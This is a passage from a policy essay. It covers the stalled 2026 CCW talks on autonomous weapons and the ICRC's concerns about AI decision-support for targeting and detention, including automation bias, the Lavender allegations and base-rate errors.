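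By August 2026 the original deadline was out of reach. In their renewed appeal, published by the ICRC, Guterres and Spoljaric asked for negotiations to "begin now" and no longer named a year for finishing them. The ICRC's working paper asked for a mandate to negotiate in 2027. On 4 September the GGE adopted its report on three years of sessions. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described the report as heavily watered down and blamed those two countries. EJIL: Talk! asked in the headline of *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) whether states had reached "Consensus Without Agreement".

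The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold gives the most detailed account of what followed. He supports a treaty, and some of his reporting on closed meetings is second-hand, but he traces the changes in the text closely.

At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Delegations were also arguing over whether a protocol should "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary", a continuation of the old dispute about whether new law is needed.

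On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Treaty supporters then made a series of concessions to win over Russia and the United States. They replaced the protocol with an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding parts, with a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

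States must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but they have not agreed on what it will contain or whether it will be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

The noun in the Geneva mandate, "instrument", probably matters more than the verb, which attracted most of the attention. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a proposal from Russia itself, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty five years later. The Geneva mandate mentions only an instrument, so any state can spend the coming sessions arguing that it should be a declaration. After three years of work, the mandate goes only slightly further than the one from 2023, in that states are now supposed to write an instrument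 and not just elements of one.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding rules. On 3 December, its Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which urges states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, the part of the ICRC's 2021 position that had fared worst.

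### Consensus or a treaty without the major powers

Under the CCW's consensus rule, any state can block a decision. The CCW's advantage is that Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all take part, so whatever they agree to would bind armies that can build these weapons in large numbers. The August appeal called the November conference the "clearest path available" to negotiations. After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about the matter would have to go elsewhere. Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* also argues for a forum where the consensus rule can't block progress.

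Governments have gone elsewhere for weapons treaties before. When CCW talks in 1996 produced only weak restrictions on mines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban separately, and they concluded the Mine Ban Convention the following year. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, so its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days. The ICRC does not object in principle to a treaty that only some states join. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said in Vienna in 2024 that recent IHL treaties had saved lives "even if they are not ratified by all states" and had influenced arms manufacturers around the world.

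But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Mine Ban Convention because they fear Russia, which never joined it. In their post, Droege and Brehm reject the idea that mines would make such countries safer. They may well be right, but their argument depends on mines having little military use compared with the harm they do. It would be much harder to convince a government on Russia's border that autonomous drones offer only a false promise of security, when jamming makes remote-controlled drones useless and the enemy has drones that don't need a radio link. The states most likely to face these weapons would have the strongest reasons to stay out of a treaty or leave it.

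The choice therefore depends on what the treaty is for. The CCW is the better place to settle how existing law applies, since a shared reading is of little use unless the armies that now disagree accept it. But the record since 2021 suggests that states won't agree by consensus to ban weapons that target people. The GGE's draft of August 2026 contained no such ban, and in November the conference dropped even the general reference to prohibitions from its own text. A separate treaty could include the ban from the start. It would not bind Russia, but it could stop many other armies from buying such weapons and make companies more reluctant to sell them.

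States could continue the Geneva talks while a smaller group drafts a ban. But governments that want to avoid the stricter treaty could cite those talks as a reason to wait. The ICRC left both options open in 2021, when it offered to support any initiative that addressed its concerns effectively and in good time.

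## AI that advises on whom to attack or detain

Droege told the Security Council that three military uses of AI carry significant risks: autonomous weapons, decision-making, and information and communication technologies (mostly cyber operations). The treaty she wants would cover only autonomous weapons.

An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends an action, such as an attack or a detention, to a person who formally decides. It therefore falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, like the sentry gun that fires only when a person authorises the shot. An army that gave up autonomous weapons could still bomb people whom an AI system had recommended as targets.

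### From data to attack

Suppose an army is looking for members of an armed group in a city. A decision-support system might help it in five steps:

1. **Data.** The army collects satellite images, sensor readings, social media posts and mobile phone signals.
2. **Pattern matching.** The software compares residents with people the army already believes to be fighters. A man who often changes phones and calls the same numbers as they do gets a high score.
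3. **Recommendation.** Everyone above a certain score goes on a list. A lower threshold catches more fighters, but also more civilians.
4. **Human review.** An officer decides whether the law allows an attack on each person and how much harm to civilians to expect.
5. **Attack.** A crew finds the man, checks that he is the right one, and holds fire if the situation has changed.

Mistakes can enter well before the review. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of 11 April 2025 warned that training data can lose their value soon after a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. If several systems feed into one decision, an error in one can spread to the others.

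The officer in step four is supposed to catch these mistakes. Droege warned that the speed and scale of such systems, made worse by automation bias, might lead to "simple rubber-stamping by the human user". Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it.

AI does make targeting faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting system, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. Armies could use the time saved to examine each target more carefully, but Laurent Gisel of the ICRC, interviewed in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction'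 of War* (Gault, 2026), sees them producing targets faster and more often and then attacking them sooner.

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military replied that it uses no AI system to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think that the account of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected how much doubt Israeli commanders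 were willing to accept. Outsiders can't determine which account is right without the military's records.

### How a good system can flag mostly civilians

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Droege. A city has 100,000 inhabitants, 500 of them fighters. A system finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | People | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
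| Fighters | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Civilians | 99,500 | 995 | 98,505 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,445 | 98,555 |

The system correctly classifies almost 99% of the city's people, yet 69% of those it flags are civilians. The city has 199 civilians for every fighter, so even a small error rate among civilians means the system wrongly flags many of them.

The illustration also shows that a commander can learn little from a phrase like "90% accurate" without knowing what it measures. Abraham's sources said that a manual check of several hundred names had found Lavender right about 90% of the time, which would mean that about one in ten people on its list was there by mistake. The system in the illustration finds 90% of the fighters, but about seven in ten of the names it lists are mistakes.

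To tell fighters from civilians among the people the system flags, a reviewer needs evidence that the software did not use. If the system flagged a man because of his phone calls, looking at the same calls again will only confirm the pattern, which could also fit a fighter's brother or taxi driver. A surveillance video of him carrying ammunition would help, as would a reliable informant. The reviewer also needs to know why the system flagged him, how old the data are and how often earlier recommendations proved wrong. If doubt remains, the law requires the attacker to treat him as a civilian.

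Suppose such an independent check confirms 90% of the fighters and wrongly confirms 5% of the civilians. It would leave 405 fighters and about 50 civilians, which is far better, though still terrible for those civilians. But one officer, who could finish the full list in eight hours at 20 seconds a name, would need 36 working weeks at an hour a name.

### How strong is automation bias?

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers trust algorithms too much. In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target to identify. The cadets then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better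 calibrated.

This is mildly reassuring, but the cadets were students who took a survey of about 12 minutes for a small course bonus, and the study can't show that military training caused the difference. Gisel pointed out that people trust machines more when they are tired, stressed or rushed, as soldiers usually are.

Other research also suggests that automation bias depends on who is deciding and how much they care. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work resembling their real jobs.

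More reliable software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen the system get fifty targets right is likely to check the next one less carefully.

Teaching officers to distrust the machine could also get people killed. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

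Automation bias is therefore a serious risk, but training and incentives can probably reduce it. The number of names to review may be the harder problem. Even an officer who trusts the system exactly as much as its accuracy warrants can't find independent evidence about a stranger in 20 seconds, and nobody in the experiments was given a list of 1,445 names.

### Detention

In New York, Droege also spoke of the "Kafkaesque scenario" of algorithms deciding whom to detain. On 13 November 2025, she shared on Bluesky a fuller treatment by her ICRC colleagues Hackett and Comninos (2025). *Outsourcing humanity* examines how AI might help choose detainees, run detention facilities and review whether to release detainees.

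The strictest requirements concern the internment of civilians, which means holding them for security reasons without a criminal charge. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a state may intern foreign civilians on its own territory only if its security makes this absolutely necessary, and civilians in territory it occupies only for imperative reasons of security. It must decide on each person individually and review the decision regularly, normally about every six months. Internees can also challenge the decision, and to do so they need to know the reasons for it.

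A threat score fits badly with these rules. It shows that a woman resembles people whom the army considered dangerous, whereas the legal test is whether she herself is dangerous. If she knew that the score was based on her calls to a certain number, she might explain that the number is her landlord's. But the officials may not understand how the software produced the score, and they may keep some of the evidence secret. Hackett and Comninos call this a double black box and conclude that a system that cannot give internees meaningful reasons is unlikely to be lawful.

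A state may hold prisoners of war without showing that each one is a threat, so a threat score matters less when they are first detained. AI could instead track their movements around a camp, so that fewer guards are needed. Internment is not a punishment, so the law requires the camp to let prisoners move about fairly freely, which software designed for a high-security prison might not allow. The ICRC also insists in its submission that staff keep direct contact with detainees. A guard who talks to prisoners every day may notice before any system does that one has stopped eating.

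One argument for using AI here is that it could be more consistent than tired or prejudiced officials. Hackett and Comninos reply that software trained on biased data repeats the bias, though they admit nobody can guarantee human impartiality either. They suggest "shadow testing", in which the system runs alongside real operations but has no part in the decisions, and experts examine its results afterwards. This is a sensible way to catch absurd recommendations, but it is less useful for measuring accuracy, because nobody finds out what an interned person would have done if free.

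Human review is more likely to work for decisions about detention than for targeting. Detention usually leaves time for a hearing, and the authorities can release someone they interned by mistake, although they can't give back the lost months.

### Cyber operations

Droege warned briefly about cyber operations. AI can find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's computer systems, but she said it also raises the risk of indiscriminate attacks, damage to civilian infrastructure and uncontrolled escalation. Military and civilian networks are often connected, so an attack on an army's communications could also shut down a hospital's. The ICRC demands a weapons treaty, but its submission only asks states to consider whether existing law is enough for increasingly autonomous cyber tools or new limits are needed.

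### The human-centred approach

For everything outside the treaty, Droege asked states to adopt a "human-centred approach". In the ICRC's submission, this means paying attention both to the people whom AI may harm and to the legal duties of the people who use it. She pointed governments to the submission's preliminary recommendations. Their guiding principle is the preservation of human judgement, and they also include the following:

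- Armed forces should first ask whether to use AI for a task at all. They must never build decision-support systems into the command and control of nuclear weapons, or let them feed targets directly to weapons that attack people autonomously.
- Developers should let users see how the system got from its data to its result, how current the data are, and how to challenge the output.
- Developers should test systems against enemy deception, with realistic civilian behaviour and with the people who will use them, and test again after any significant change or disappointing results in combat.
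- States must include these systems in legal reviews when they form part of a weapon or of how an army uses it. They should consider reviewing all others that inform decisions to use force or detain.
- Armed forces should train every user.

Droege used her argument from the history of weapons to reject the claim that military AI spares civilians. But the ICRC accepts in its submission that careful use of AI may improve compliance with the law, and notes that some armies already use computers to estimate civilian casualties before an attack. It also suggests tools to track where civilians are or recognise protective emblems. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* dismisses such "imagined benefits" and asks states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until there are international rules.

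The submission's argument is more convincing, provided that finding civilians is kept separate from finding targets. A tool that warns a commander about a clinic next to the target helps with precautions, and an army can use it without letting software suggest whom to attack or detain. Even then, a commander may take a clinic's absence from the map as proof that there is none. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, an article on protecting civilian infrastructure, argues that these systems shape what commanders can foresee, and that protection depends less on the systems' technical performance than on the legal discipline and judgement of the people using them.

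A more damaging objection is that the recommendations are not binding and are too vague to enforce. They set no minimum time for a review, no maximum error rate and no number of independent sources. A general could claim that the officer with 20 seconds per name is exercising human judgement, and they would not clearly prove him wrong. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper from the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, argues that time pressure and automation bias already make human control an illusion, and calls for binding standards. Article 36 wants states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results.

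The ICRC can reply that the underlying duties are already binding, since an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever software is involved. The bans on nuclear use and on direct links to anti-personnel weapons are also clear enough to put into a treaty. But "feasible" leaves a lot of room for interpretation during a war, and compliance with the most important recommendation, to preserve human judgement, is the hardest to check.

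Armies could make rubber-stamping easier to detect by recording what independent evidence supported each target, how long the review took and how often reviewers rejected a target. In the illustration, a careful reviewer should reject at least two-thirds of the names. If the records showed that officers had rejected only one in a hundred, an investigator would have good evidence of rubber-stamping. The ICRC recommends after-action reviews, but armies would probably keep such figures secret unless a binding rule required disclosure.
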